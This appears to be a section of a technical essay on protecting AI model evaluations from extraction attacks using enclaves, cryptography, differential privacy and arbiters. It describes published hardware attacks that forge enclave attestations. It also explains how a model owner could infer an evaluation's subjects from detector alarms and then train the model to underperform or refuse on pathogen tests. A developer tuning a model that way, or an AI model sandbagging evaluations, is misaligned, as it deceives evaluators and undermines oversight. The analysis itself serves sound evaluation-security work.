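WhatsApp's service is the clearest example of a classifier that reads private messages inside an enclave. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a central program that passes each request to one or more models, some of which may classify their inputs. Meta designed the system so that the company can't infer a classifier's result, even from the size of the messages between the central program and the models. The security firm NCC Group (2025) reviewed the message-summary feature, including the instructions for an "Output Guard", a language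 model whose name suggests that it checks the summaries.

An extraction detector would need to report a result to the company and keep a history for each user, both of which WhatsApp's design deliberately rules out. The service can't build a history because it hides which user is asking and keeps no messages after a session ends. An evaluation avoids only the problem of hidden identity, since the model owner already knows who the evaluator is.

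Gloria Z proposes a system closer to what an owner would want. The enclave would run every input through safety classifiers and pass anything suspicious to a second private system to handle. The enclave would also log basic facts about each run, such as the computing power used, in a record that nobody could secretly change. For extraction, the second system could be a larger language model that checks whether a flagged window is an ordinary test. This could greatly reduce false alarms if the model recognised benchmarks well, but the evaluator could try to fool it.

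Logs need the same scrutiny as the verdict. Engineers want error messages and performance figures from any service they run, and NCC Group's review of WhatsApp covered both logging and metrics. A log that recorded the length of each query would give the owner far more information than a single yes-or-no verdict. The agreement in step 1 should therefore list every output of the enclave, including what it may report when something goes wrong.

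### What the detector costs to run

*MLCapsule* seems to have the only published timings for an extraction detector in an enclave. With 3,000 stored pictures, PRADA took 35 milliseconds to check a handwritten digit, compared with 2.6 milliseconds outside the enclave. For large pictures of traffic signs, it took 2.2 seconds, compared with 0.44 seconds outside. Part of the slowdown was due to limited memory, since SGX gave programs only about 90 MB at the time. Newer enclaves can protect a whole virtual machine and have much more memory.

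Liu and colleagues don't report how long the MMD detector takes inside an enclave. Outside one, it takes 1.3 seconds per window. If that time grew by a factor of 13.5, as PRADA's did on digits, a window would take about 18 seconds, or 12 milliseconds per query. A language model usually needs much longer than that to write an answer.

Running the language model costs far more, particularly without a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1 on ordinary processors in an enclave for $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. Without an enclave, the same processors cost $2.61 and a graphics processor cost $0.12. The enclave slightly more than doubled the price, but most of the 48-fold difference between $5.80 and $0.12 came from not using a graphics processor.

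On graphics processors with a confidential mode, the cost depends on what the detector reads. A processor normally records the sequence of operations for producing a token and replays it with a single instruction. Tools that read the model's internal activations have to interrupt this sequence, so they turn the shortcut off. The main processor must then send hundreds of instructions per token over a connection that confidential mode encrypts. McCann-Sayles and Verma give these times for one test:

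| How the model runs | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut on | 0.445 s | 0.494 s |
| Shortcut off | 1.589 s | 2.114 s |
| Shortcut off, with tools reading activations | 1.567 s | 2.168 s |

In confidential mode, reading activations made the model more than four times slower. Detectors that use the model's internal features, such as account-aware distribution discrepancy, could cause a similar slowdown. The slowdown might be smaller in practice, because McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning the shortcut off only for the layers that the tools read, and such a detector needs only one layer. The MMD detector uses only the text of the queries, so the shortcut can stay on.

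## Hardware attacks on enclaves, and cryptographic substitutes

An agreed detector running inside an enclave is only as trustworthy as the hardware. If the hardware's protections fail, the losses depend on who hosts the machine. A model owner could read the evaluator's questions, while an evaluator could take the weights and would no longer need to copy the model through its answers. A cloud company hosting the machine for both sides could take both the questions and the weights.

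A forged attestation could do as much damage. It would let a dishonest evaluator remove the detector, or replace it with one that never raises an alarm, and still show the owner the expected hash. The owner would then send the decryption key for the weights to an unprotected machine. A dishonest owner could also forge an attestation to run a detector that copies out every question.

### Attacks published since 2025

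In the recent physical attacks, researchers put an interposer, a small circuit board, on the path that encrypted data takes between the processor and the memory modules. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, traces the weakness to how Intel extended encryption to larger memories. Intel's enclaves for personal computers could encrypt up to 512 MB of memory. To reach 1 TB on servers, Intel chose a scheme that always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, so someone watching the memory can recognise repeated values. The scheme also lacks protection against replay, so the processor can't tell old data from current data.

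Two attacks from 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on servers with older DDR4 memory. WireTap only observed the encrypted memory of Intel's SGX enclaves, while Battering RAM could also change it. Intel (2025) acknowledges that both can expose attestation keys. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Battering RAM also breaks AMD's SEV-SNP. KU Leuven (2025), whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, says that attackers could reach the machine through maintenance staff or government surveillance, and that the attack leaves no trace.

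Chuang and colleagues then attacked the newer DDR5 memory with less than $1,000 of equipment, much of it second-hand. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that counted as fully up to date, which let them sign reports for software running without protection. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. An evaluator would need these abilities to remove a detector unnoticed.

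The newest physical attack, described in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), is cheaper still. The researchers needed $159 in parts and one brief visit to the machine, and did the rest in software. On Intel's TDX, they read another virtual machine's protected memory and made a rogue machine attest as a trusted one. A stronger TDX setting would prevent the memory reads but not the forged attestation. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the team considers this the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. The Gemini pilot used TDX in Google's own cloud, so AVERI was also trusting Google to keep people from tampering with the machine.

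Someone who controls the host's software may be able to attack an enclave without physical access to the hardware. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues recovered prompts from language models in TDX by observing which parts of memory the software used while splitting the text into tokens. The recovered prompts were on average 91.5 percent similar to the originals for Llama 3.2 and 94.2 percent similar for Gemma 3. A model owner who hosts the evaluation could use this method to read the test questions.

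A text detector could make this leak worse, because its embedding model also has to split every query into tokens, which gives the host a second chance to observe that process. The detector would therefore also need a tokenizer whose memory use doesn't depend on the text, like the one Hornetz and colleagues built with an acceptable loss of speed.

AMD had similar trouble in November 2026. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two attacks on SEV-SNP that require control of the hypervisor, the program that manages a server's virtual machines. Skyfall recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine. Mior, which also requires control of the startup firmware, could read and change protected memory and make a malicious machine attest as a harmless one. The memory attack worked in all 1,000 attempts, though the team tested only one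 processor.

Even a genuine attestation report doesn't protect data that then goes to a different server. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which a client checks a legitimate server but ends up encrypting its data for a malicious one. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none prevented this. WhatsApp's private AI service was among the systems affected.

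Nvidia's graphics processors depend on the main processor's enclave. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that a remote user checks Intel's and Nvidia's reports together, so a forged Intel report undermines the whole check. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 also leaves its own memory and its direct links to other H100s unencrypted, whereas its successor, the B100, encrypts both. The missing encryption probably mattered little in the AILuminate test, which used a single H100, because the memory sits in the same package as the processor and is hard to tap.

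### How the vendors replied

Intel and AMD do not promise to protect against attackers who can physically tamper with a server. Intel says its memory encryption provides only limited confidentiality against such attackers and no protection against altered or replayed data. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that these attacks are out of scope. AMD took the same position in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), its reply to the Battering RAM team, and in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and planned no mitigations for either attack. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no microcode update can change the encryption on current processors. The weakness will therefore last as long as these chips stay in use.

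Chipmakers respond differently to attacks through software. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) leaves the remedy to developers, who can prevent the leak by following Intel's guidelines for software inside the enclave. AMD listed fixes for Mior and Skyfall in August 2026 and planned to send server makers the necessary platform firmware in November and December. Attestation reports include firmware versions, so the parties to an evaluation could reject any machine without the latest fixes, but this helps only if the report is genuine.

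The main remedy for physical attacks is to control where the machine is. Chuang and colleagues note that some services now accept only chips on a list or check that a chip is in a secure data centre, which is the problem *Proof of Cloud* (2025) addresses. For an evaluation, the two sides could rent a machine from a cloud company that neither controls, and the owner could release the weights only to that machine's chip. Tying the key release to that chip should also make diverted connections less useful.

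### Companies and rival states

Two companies could probably accept a rented machine. The cloud company would risk its business by tampering with the machine, and either side could sue. They also have little reason to think that Intel or AMD would favour one of them.

Rival states have none of these assurances. A state may refuse to let its most capable model leave its territory, and it can then hold the machine for as long as it likes. It can also force a data centre to grant access. De Meulemeester and colleagues list such coercion, dishonest insiders and tampering during delivery as ways to install an interposer. Gloria Z calls extracting keys in this way "relatively low-hanging fruit" for a party to an international treaty.

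The vendor's nationality matters because anyone who can use its certification keys can produce valid reports for software that isn't running, even without the chip. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American. If a US institute tested a Chinese company's model on their hardware, the company would have to trust that the US government could not persuade or force a vendor to certify a fake. With a Chinese chip, the institute would have the same worry about the Chinese government. Gloria Z thinks it is probably unacceptable to rely only on vendors from one country and suggests spreading trust across several keys.

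Signatures from both an American and a Chinese vendor would make a report harder to forge. But they wouldn't protect the questions if one machine still held them all and someone tapped its memory. Spreading that risk would require splitting the data across machines.

### Computing on hidden queries

Secure multi-party computation does this by splitting each number into random-looking shares. Suppose an evaluator wants to hide 7 and all arithmetic wraps around at 100. It could give 62 to one computer and 45 to another, because their sum, 107, wraps around to 7. Neither share alone reveals anything about the hidden number. The computers can add hidden numbers without communicating, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them, and a language model does billions of multiplications for every token.

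In *PUMA* (2023), Dong, Lu and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA-7B this way on three computers. None of the computers could see the weights or the prompt unless two of them colluded. Producing one token took about five minutes. At that speed, 1,500 answers of 1,000 tokens each would take 14 years. A newer system would have to be about 5,000 times faster to finish in a day.

Homomorphic encryption needs only the evaluator and the model owner. The evaluator encrypts its questions and sends them to the owner, who runs the model on them without being able to read them and returns encrypted answers. The evaluator decrypts the answers and never sees the weights. The method in *Secure Transformer Inference Made Non-interactive* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) took about 37 seconds on graphics processors for one pass through BERT-base, a model with about 110 million parameters.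 Gloria Z reports that researchers generally consider enclaves more practical for private use of AI models.

A detector could run on the same encrypted queries, but its result would also be encrypted, and only the evaluator has the key. The evaluator could report that the detector found no extraction even if it had. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to prove that it had decrypted the result correctly, or the two sides would have to share the key.

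The detector's own arithmetic is much easier to do in secret. In MMD, which compares a window of queries with a reference set, the first two terms each depend on only one set, so each side can calculate its own. Only the average similarity between the sets needs data from both. A standard approximation turns each embedding $x$ into a list $z(x)$ of, say, 2,000 numbers, chosen so that $z(x)\cdot z(y)\approx k(x,y)$. Then

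$$\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)\approx \bar z_X\cdot\bar z_Y,$$

where $\bar z_X$ and $\bar z_Y$ are the averages of the two sides' lists. The parties therefore need only about 2,000 joint multiplications, plus a comparison with the threshold. They would have to use the approximation for all three terms and recalculate the threshold. The owner could even keep its reference set secret.

But the evaluator could enter the average of some harmless benchmark and send the model different questions. Keeping the queries private adds little overhead here, and most of the overhead comes from making sure that they are the right queries.

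### Proving that the queries obey a rule

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. The evaluator would first commit to its queries $q_1,\dots,q_n$ by hashing them together with a secret random number $r$ and sending the owner the hash $C$. It could no longer change the queries, and the owner couldn't read them. The evaluator would then prove that it knows queries and a number $r$ for which

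$$C=\mathrm{Hash}(q_1,\dots,q_n,r)\quad\text{and}\quad s(q_1,\dots,q_n)\le\tau.$$

Here $s$ is the detector's score and $\tau$ is the agreed threshold. An evaluator whose queries score too high cannot produce a valid proof, so a missing proof serves as the alarm.

Counting multiplications gives a rough estimate of how much computation this could save compared with proving a whole model run. The estimate assumes 1,500 queries of 100 tokens each, answers of 1,000 tokens each, and a target model with 70 billion parameters.

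| Computation | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| Comparing the embeddings with twenty reference batches | 18 billion |
| Turning the queries into embeddings | 3.2 trillion |
| Running the target model | 116,000 trillion |

Even including the embeddings, the detector does about 36,000 times less arithmetic than the model, or roughly as much as a 13-billion-parameter model does on 250 tokens. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) proved a pass through a model of that size in under 15 minutes. If a proof for the detector took ten minutes and proving time grew in proportion to the arithmetic, a proof for the whole model run would take about 250 days. I know of no one who has tried such a proof for MMD, and proof systems handle exponentials and many short texts less efficiently than you would expect from the amount of arithmetic.

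Simpler rules would require much less computation because they don't need an embedding model. An evaluator could prove that it has at most 500 queries, or that each appears on a list a third party signed earlier.

To prove to the evaluator that it ran the right model, the owner normally has to see the query. A proof about the queries keeps them hidden from the owner, but something else must then run the model on them in secret. That would probably be an enclave, which would check that each query matches the commitment. Someone who forged an attestation still couldn't forge the proof, but could steal the weights or run other queries on the model. Proofs about the queries also don't suit tests of AI agents, because the evaluator can't commit to the agents' prompts in advance.

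### Two precedents from network security

Schools and companies often inspect the traffic on their networks, but encryption prevents this. *BlindBox* (2015), by Sherry, Lan and colleagues, lets a device on the network search encrypted traffic for forbidden keywords. The sender cuts its text into short pieces, encrypts each one and sends them along with the normal traffic. At the start of a connection, the device obtains encrypted versions of the keywords without getting the sender's key, and the sender doesn't learn the keywords. The device then compares these with the encrypted pieces, which reveals which keywords occur and where, but not the rest of the text. In another mode, a match lets the device decrypt the whole connection.

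Setting up a *BlindBox* connection with 3,000 rules took 97 seconds. After that, the device could search traffic at more than 100 megabits per second, enough for almost any set of test questions. *BlindBox* finds only exact matches, whereas MMD requires a measure of how similar two texts are. *BlindBox* could therefore catch a known extraction template or a repeated instruction, but not an unusual mixture of subjects.

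*BlindBox* also assumes that at least one end of the connection is honest, because a dishonest sender could supply encrypted pieces that don't match its text. In an evaluation, the sender is the suspect, so the receiving end would have to check the pieces against the text, which the owner isn't allowed to read.

*Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes* (2022), by Grubbs, Arun and colleagues, avoids this problem. The sender proves that the encrypted traffic itself obeys the network's policy, so it can't prove one message harmless and send another. The network operator sees only the encrypted traffic and the proof. One experiment filtered requests for website addresses. In favourable conditions, the operator's device took 2 to 5 milliseconds to check each proof, and the sender took several seconds to make it. Some other uses took tens of seconds, and senders might have to store hundreds of megabytes of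 data for the proof system.

At five seconds each, 1,500 proofs would take about two hours, which an evaluator could easily accept. But a request for a website's address is much shorter than most test questions, and checking it against a blocklist is much simpler than computing an embedding. MMD would fit this design in principle, with one large proof for the whole window instead of one for each query. The sender has to know the policy, so an owner who wanted to hide the reference set would also need multi-party computation.

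### A neutral inspector

The parties could also ask an inspector they both trust to run the model on the evaluator's questions, read the questions and answers, and tell the owner whether anything looked like extraction. At half a minute per question, reading 1,500 questions would take about twelve and a half hours.

An inspector might be better than MMD at distinguishing a benchmark written in one template from a distillation attempt, and could also ask the evaluator why the test needs so many similar questions. To save time, the inspector could read a random sample. If 5 percent of the questions were there for extraction, a sample of 60 would include at least one about 95 percent of the time. The inspector would still have to recognise it, which is hard from a single question.

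The main drawback is that an inspector who has read the questions may remember some of them and could be bribed or pressured, whereas an enclave can delete them. The parties could limit what leaves the room by keeping the computer offline, forbidding notes and allowing the inspector to report only an agreed sentence. They would also have to destroy the computer's drives afterwards, since those would have held the weights.

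Rival states would need an inspector from a country that both accept, and hardware that neither could have altered. They could buy several identical machines, pick one at random for the test and let technicians from both sides take another apart. This would make it risky to tamper with just one machine, though it wouldn't rule out a flaw in all of them. The inspector could also use an enclave as a second safeguard, so that someone who stole the machine could not immediately read the questions or the weights.

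## What an alarm tells the model owner about the queries

The detector's verdict depends on the evaluator's secret questions, and it has to leave the enclave. The owner can therefore learn something about the test from an alarm, or from the lack of one, even if the hardware is not compromised and every hash matches. How much the owner learns depends on the form of the verdict and on who chose the detector's settings.

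### Counting the possible outputs

*Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves that a program with $N$ possible outputs can reveal at most $\log_2 N$ bits about its secret input. The program reaches this limit only if the input completely determines the output and all $N$ outputs are equally likely. A single yes-or-no verdict therefore reveals at most 1 bit. A series of $k$ verdicts has $2^k$ possible sequences, so it reveals at most $k$ bits.

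Suppose an evaluation fills 100 windows. If it stops at the first alarm, the owner sees one of 101 outcomes, because the alarm can come in any of the 100 windows or not at all. That is at most $\log_2 101$, or about 6.7 bits. Other kinds of output can carry much more:

| What the owner receives | Possible outputs | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict for the whole test | 2 | 1 bit |
| One verdict, or a notice that the detector crashed | 3 | 1.6 bits |
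| The number of the first window with an alarm, out of 100 | 101 | 6.7 bits |
| The time of an alarm, to the second, within one day | 86,400 | 16.4 bits |
| One score between 0 and 1 with six decimal places | About 1 million | 20 bits |
| A verdict for each of 100 windows | $2^{100}$ | 100 bits |

The average leak can be far below these limits. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) gives the example of a password checker. If the password is a random string of 64 bits, a guess is almost certain to be wrong, and the checker's answer reveals only about $3.5\times10^{-18}$ bits on average. If right and wrong are equally likely, the answer reveals one bit. By the same calculation, a detector that raises an alarm in 1 percent of evaluations reveals about 0.08 bits per evaluation on average.

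An honest detector that rarely raises an alarm leaks very little about the queries, and even a full bit can't contain the text of a query. But one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question about the queries, and an owner who controls the detector's settings can choose that question.

### A reference set with a subject missing

Suppose the owner supplies the reference set and first removes every question about pathogens. Let $P$ be the distribution of the remaining questions and $S$ that of pathogen questions. If a share $\rho$ of the evaluator's test is about pathogens and the rest resembles the reference set, the mixture formula for contaminated reference sets becomes

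$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(\text{reference},\text{test})=\rho^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,S).$$

This is zero if the test has no pathogen questions and grows quickly with their share, so the model owner can now tell from the alarm whether the evaluators are testing pathogens.

The owner could infer quite reliably whether a test contains pathogen questions. Liu and colleagues' detector flagged about 94 percent of windows when a tenth of each window came from a source missing from the reference set. Suppose it does equally well on pathogen questions and flags 1 percent of tests without them. An owner who starts at even odds would be 99 percent sure after an alarm that the test contains pathogen questions, and would put the chance at about 6 percent without one. In practice the owner would be less certain, because an honest test can trigger the detector for other reasons, such as a shared template. Still, without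 seeing any of the questions, the owner could train the model to do badly on pathogen questions, or to refuse them more often, before the next test.

Researchers have shown something similar with software that scans private photographs. Several governments have discussed putting a program on people's phones that compares each picture with a database of known illegal images before the phone encrypts and sends it. The program compares short fingerprints, which a neural network computes so that edited copies of a picture still match. Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, trained such a network to recognise one chosen person as well. It identified that person 67 percent of the time and was no worse at finding illegal images. To activate the hidden function, they only had to add one picture to the database, and because it looked illegal,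 an auditor would have no reason to remove it. The network didn't react to faces in general, so ordinary testing would probably not have exposed the hidden function.

*Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (Hooda, 2022) describes an attack that used the same kind of scanner to watch chosen places. The attack succeeded more than 40 percent of the time when the attacker had tampered with 5 percent of the database. Making the scanner better at catching altered illegal images also made it more useful for surveillance.

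A photo scanner compares each picture with every entry separately, so one planted entry is enough to flag a matching picture. MMD averages over the whole reference set, so one extra query among 1,500 barely changes the result. To change it much, an owner would have to add or remove a sizeable group of queries, which the evaluator is more likely to notice. The encoder needs more care, because an owner who supplied it could have trained it to place pathogen questions far from all others, and the reference set would still look normal. The parties should use a public encoder that someone else released before negotiations began.

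A missing subject is harder to spot than a planted one. An evaluator that notices pathogen questions are missing can't ask the owner to add them without revealing that it plans to test that subject. It could ask the owner to add many subjects, most of which it doesn't plan to test. It could also run the detector privately on its real questions before approving the settings, but this would help a dishonest evaluator too.

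### Who may influence the verdict

Computer scientists who study information flow call the deliberate release of secret information "declassification". *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) describes a rule for it, robust declassification, under which an untrusted party must not influence what the program releases or when. A program follows the rule if it releases the same information across runs in which the attacker behaves differently. An owner who can change the reference set after seeing the evaluator's plans breaks this rule, even if the detector never outputs more than one bit.

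*Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) discusses a small program by Wittbold and Johnson that shows why counting the bits released isn't enough. The program picks a secret random bit $x$ and sends it to a user who may see secrets. The user replies with a number $y$, and the program publishes $x\oplus(y \bmod 2)$, where $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1. Since $x$ is random, the published bit should reveal nothing about $y$. But a user who wants to leak another secret bit, $z$, can reply with $y=z\oplus x$. The two copies of $x$ then cancel, and the program publishes $z$, a bit the user chose, while still releasing only one bit.

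The remedy for an evaluation is to fix the encoder, reference set, threshold and window size before the test, and to allow changes only with the other side's approval. In this research, such approval is said to "endorse" the owner's data, meaning that the program may trust it. *Nonmalleable Information Flow* warns that endorsing secret data makes such exploits possible. The evaluator therefore has good reason not to approve a reference set it can't read, or at least to have someone it trusts read the set first.

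### Scores, times and repeated runs

If the enclave also reports the detector's score and the reference set has no pathogen questions, the owner could estimate how much of the test is about pathogens. It would write some pathogen questions of its own and calculate $\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,S)$. If the result is 0.2 and the detector reports 0.018, then $\rho=\sqrt{0.018/0.2}=0.3$, so pathogens make up about 30 percent of the test.

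A precise score can reveal even more if someone designs the calculation for that purpose. Machine-learning competitions often keep the correct labels secret and score entries by log-loss, which measures how well the predicted probabilities match the labels. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) shows that one carefully chosen set of predictions can recover every label from a single score, if the score has enough digits. As a simple illustration, if the labels have weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, each total corresponds to exactly one combination of labels. Some of the paper's attacks work even with limited precision or with noise added to the score.

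Timing can also reveal information, as Gloria Z points out for enclaves in general. If the enclave sends a verdict as soon as each window is finished, the owner can measure how long each took. Slow windows suggest long answers, which might mean coding tasks or difficult problems. If an alarm comes in window 37 and the owner knows roughly how the evaluator orders its tests, the owner can guess which tests caused it.

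An owner who can repeat the run can work out the score from verdicts alone. The owner sets the threshold at the midpoint of the possible range, then at the midpoint of whichever half contains the score, and so on. Ten runs narrow the score to about a thousandth of the original range. The owner could also keep the threshold fixed and remove a different subject from the reference set each time.

The enclave can prevent most of this by sending one verdict per evaluation, without a score, at a time agreed in advance. A crash should count as an alarm, so that it doesn't become a third outcome. The parties also need a way to notice extra runs. The prototype enclave by Schnabl and colleagues publishes each audit result to a transparency log, with hashes of the model, the audit code and the questions. A similar log of verdicts would show whether anyone had obtained a second one. The hash of the questions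 should include a secret random number, because otherwise an owner who guessed the whole set could confirm the guess by hashing it.

If the evaluator gets no answers until the whole test is over, it can't use the early ones to write better follow-up questions. The parties also have to combine many windows into one verdict. If any of 100 windows can trigger the alarm and each has an independent 1 percent chance of a false one, 63 percent of honest tests will fail. Keeping the total at 1 percent requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.01 percent per window, and the 1,000 calibration comparisons that Liu and colleagues used are too few to set a threshold for that rate. Treating the whole test as one large window avoids this problem, but a short burst of extraction queries could then go undetected among the rest.

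### Adding noise to hide a single question

Even one honest verdict depends slightly on every question. Differential privacy limits this dependence by adding randomness. Kim and Schrab (2023), in *Differentially Private Permutation Tests*, give the standard definition. In its simplest form, a randomised program $\mathcal{A}$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $X$ and $X'$ that differ in one record and any set of outputs $O$,

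$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(X)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(X')\in O].$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that changing one record hardly changes the chance of any output. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, for example, changing one question could raise a 10 percent chance of an alarm to at most about 11 percent.

The definition does not specify what counts as a record. Under *event-level privacy*, neighbouring datasets differ in one event, such as a transaction. Here, the event is one query. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, adapts this definition of event-level privacy from Dwork and Roth (2014).

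The amount of noise depends on how far one query can move the detector's score. Liu and colleagues use an unbiased estimate of the squared MMD, but the calculation works better with an estimate of the unsquared MMD that includes each query's similarity to itself. This estimate is biased because it comes out above zero even for two honest batches, so the parties would have to recalculate the threshold.

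A kernel has a useful property that makes the derivation short. One can represent each embedding $y$ by a vector $\phi(y)$, possibly with infinitely many coordinates, so that $k(x,y)=\phi(x)\cdot\phi(y)$. The biased MMD is then the distance between two averages:

$$\mathrm{MMD}_b=\left\lVert\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m\phi(x_i)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n\phi(y_j)\right\rVert.$$

Now replace one query $y$ in the window with another query $y'$. The window's average moves by $(\phi(y')-\phi(y))/n$. For a Gaussian kernel, a query's similarity to itself is 1 and its similarity to any other query is at least 0, so

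$$\lVert\phi(y')-\phi(y)\rVert^2=k(y',y')+k(y,y)-2k(y,y')=2-2k(y,y')\le 2.$$

The average therefore moves by at most $\sqrt{2}/n$. Moving one end of a line can't change its length by more than the distance moved, so the MMD also changes by at most $\sqrt{2}/n$, which is about 0.00094 for 1,500 queries. The bound also holds for the average of four kernels and the average over twenty reference batches. Kim and Schrab prove the same bound and show that no smaller bound holds for Gaussian kernels on unrestricted data.

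The enclave then adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. It raises an alarm if

$$\mathrm{MMD}_b+\frac{\sqrt{2}}{n\varepsilon}\,\zeta>\tau,$$

where $\zeta$ is a random number from the standard Laplace distribution, with density $\tfrac12 e^{-|\zeta|}$. Shifting the score by $\sqrt2/n$ changes the probability density of any noisy score by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$, as the definition requires. Turning the noisy score into a yes or no can't weaken this protection. Kim and Schrab need twice as much noise because their test also calculates its threshold from the private data. Here, the parties set the threshold beforehand without using the evaluator's questions.

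The squared estimate would suit this method less well. According to Kim and Schrab, one record can change it by between $4/n$ and $8/n$, or 0.0027 to 0.0053 for 1,500 queries. That is large compared with the square of a small MMD, which is 0.0025 for an MMD of 0.05.

The guarantee weakens if the enclave returns several verdicts on the same queries. The values of $\varepsilon$ add up, so ten noisy verdicts at $\varepsilon=0.1$ protect the queries only as well as one verdict at $\varepsilon=1$. The guarantee also weakens if an evaluator asks each question ten times, because changing one question then changes ten queries. To give the same protection, the detector would need ten times the noise, or it could count each distinct question once.

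### Why noise can't hide the subject

If two tests differ in $m$ queries, the factor in the definition becomes $e^{m\varepsilon}$. The table compares the protection for one query with the protection for a group of 150 queries, which is a tenth of a window.

| $\varepsilon$ | Typical size of the noise | Largest factor for one query | Largest factor for 150 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00094 | 2.7 | About $10^{65}$ |
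| 0.1 | 0.0094 | 1.11 | About 3.3 million |
| 0.01 | 0.094 | 1.01 | 4.5 |

Only the last row offers much protection for the group, and its noise would ruin the detector. The typical noise in that row is 0.094, while the biased MMD of an honest window is at most about 0.037 on average. Kim and Schrab prove that noise doesn't change the order of magnitude of the smallest difference their test can detect until $\varepsilon$ falls below roughly $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.026 here. The detector could therefore easily tolerate the noise at $\varepsilon=1$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, it would probably miss more windows with a small share of extraction queries.

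Chen and Ohrimenko (2022) point out in *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* that differential privacy protects individual records, but the sensitive fact may concern the dataset as a whole. They mention Lebanon, where the 1932 census revealed the balance between religious groups, a matter so sensitive that the country has not held a census since. The subject of an evaluation is likewise a sensitive fact about the queries as a whole.

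Chen and Ohrimenko use a different guarantee, distribution privacy. Someone first lists pairs of situations that an observer must not be able to tell apart, such as "a tenth of the test is about pathogens" and "none of it is". The program then adds enough noise to make its output similar in both situations. In their experiments, this made attacks less successful and left the data much more useful than group protection did. *Attribute Privacy* (2020) separates two versions of the problem. An evaluator might want to hide how many pathogen questions this particular test contains, or that it tends to test pathogens at all.

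Distribution privacy, though, conflicts with detecting extraction. If pathogen questions and extraction queries shift the score by the same amount, noise that hides one shift also hides the other. The evaluator's main protection against a rigged reference set is therefore its right to inspect and reject the set. Noise mostly protects against an owner who already knows nearly all the questions and wants to confirm one more.

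### What should happen after an alarm

Since a large share of alarms could be false, the parties need to agree beforehand on what happens after an alarm. No published procedure seems to cover this for extraction, so the rules below are suggestions.

The enclave could stop the test. This would save computing time but add little protection for the model if the enclave is already withholding the answers. It would also suit an owner who never wanted the evaluation. Bucknall and colleagues observe that evaluations depend on voluntary agreements and that owners can walk away without repercussions. A false alarm would give an unwilling owner a better excuse to leave, because the owner could claim that the evaluator had tried to copy the model.

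It would be better to finish the test and withhold the transcripts. The enclave could still release the total score, which is useless for distillation. An honest evaluator would lose some detail but keep its main result, and the owner would gain much less from a false alarm. This doesn't help with tests that people have to grade, since those have no score until someone reads the answers.

An arbiter could settle the dispute using an encrypted log, kept by the enclave, of the flagged queries and answers, the scores and the reference set. Both sides would name the arbiter in advance, and nobody else could open the log. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary who can see the whole evaluation, but an arbiter would see only the logs of disputed evaluations. The enclave could split the decryption key between the arbiter and the evaluator, so that the arbiter couldn't open the log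 alone. The evaluator would have a reason to hand over its part, because it wouldn't get the transcripts until the arbiter had ruled.

The arbiter could start with the queries that contributed most to the score, which are those much more similar to the rest of the window than to the reference set. If they are all about pathogens and the reference set has no such questions, that gap in the set caused the alarm. If they are thousands of school mathematics exercises and the evaluation was supposed to test hacking, the evaluator should explain why they were sent.

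The evaluator should give its explanation only to the arbiter. Telling the owner "your reference set has no questions about pathogens" might clear the evaluator of suspicion, but it would also reveal more about the queries than the alarm did. The arbiter would report one of three findings to the owner: extraction, an ordinary test, or undecided.

Rerunning the same queries with new noise and new reference batches is cheaper than using an arbiter, but it shows only whether the alarm came from bad luck in those random draws. If the test's template or subject triggered the alarm, an honest evaluator will fail again. Each rerun also gives the owner another verdict, so there should be at most one, with exactly the same settings. Schnabl and colleagues note that an audit can run separately on several kinds of enclave, so that the parties can choose which attestation to trust. A rerun on another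 vendor's hardware could therefore help if someone suspects a forged report, but a flaw in either machine could then expose the questions.

An evaluator who was copying the model would probably blame an alarm on chance, but that excuse becomes less convincing with each alarm. If the agreed false-alarm rate is 1 percent and alarms are independent, an honest evaluator has only about a 1 in 9,000 chance of three or more alarms in ten tests. But tests by the same evaluator often share a format, so one harmless habit could cause all three alarms. Repeated alarms should therefore send the case to the arbiter automatically, but not count as proof. The evaluator also shouldn't be able to avoid a verdict by cancelling a test that has begun.

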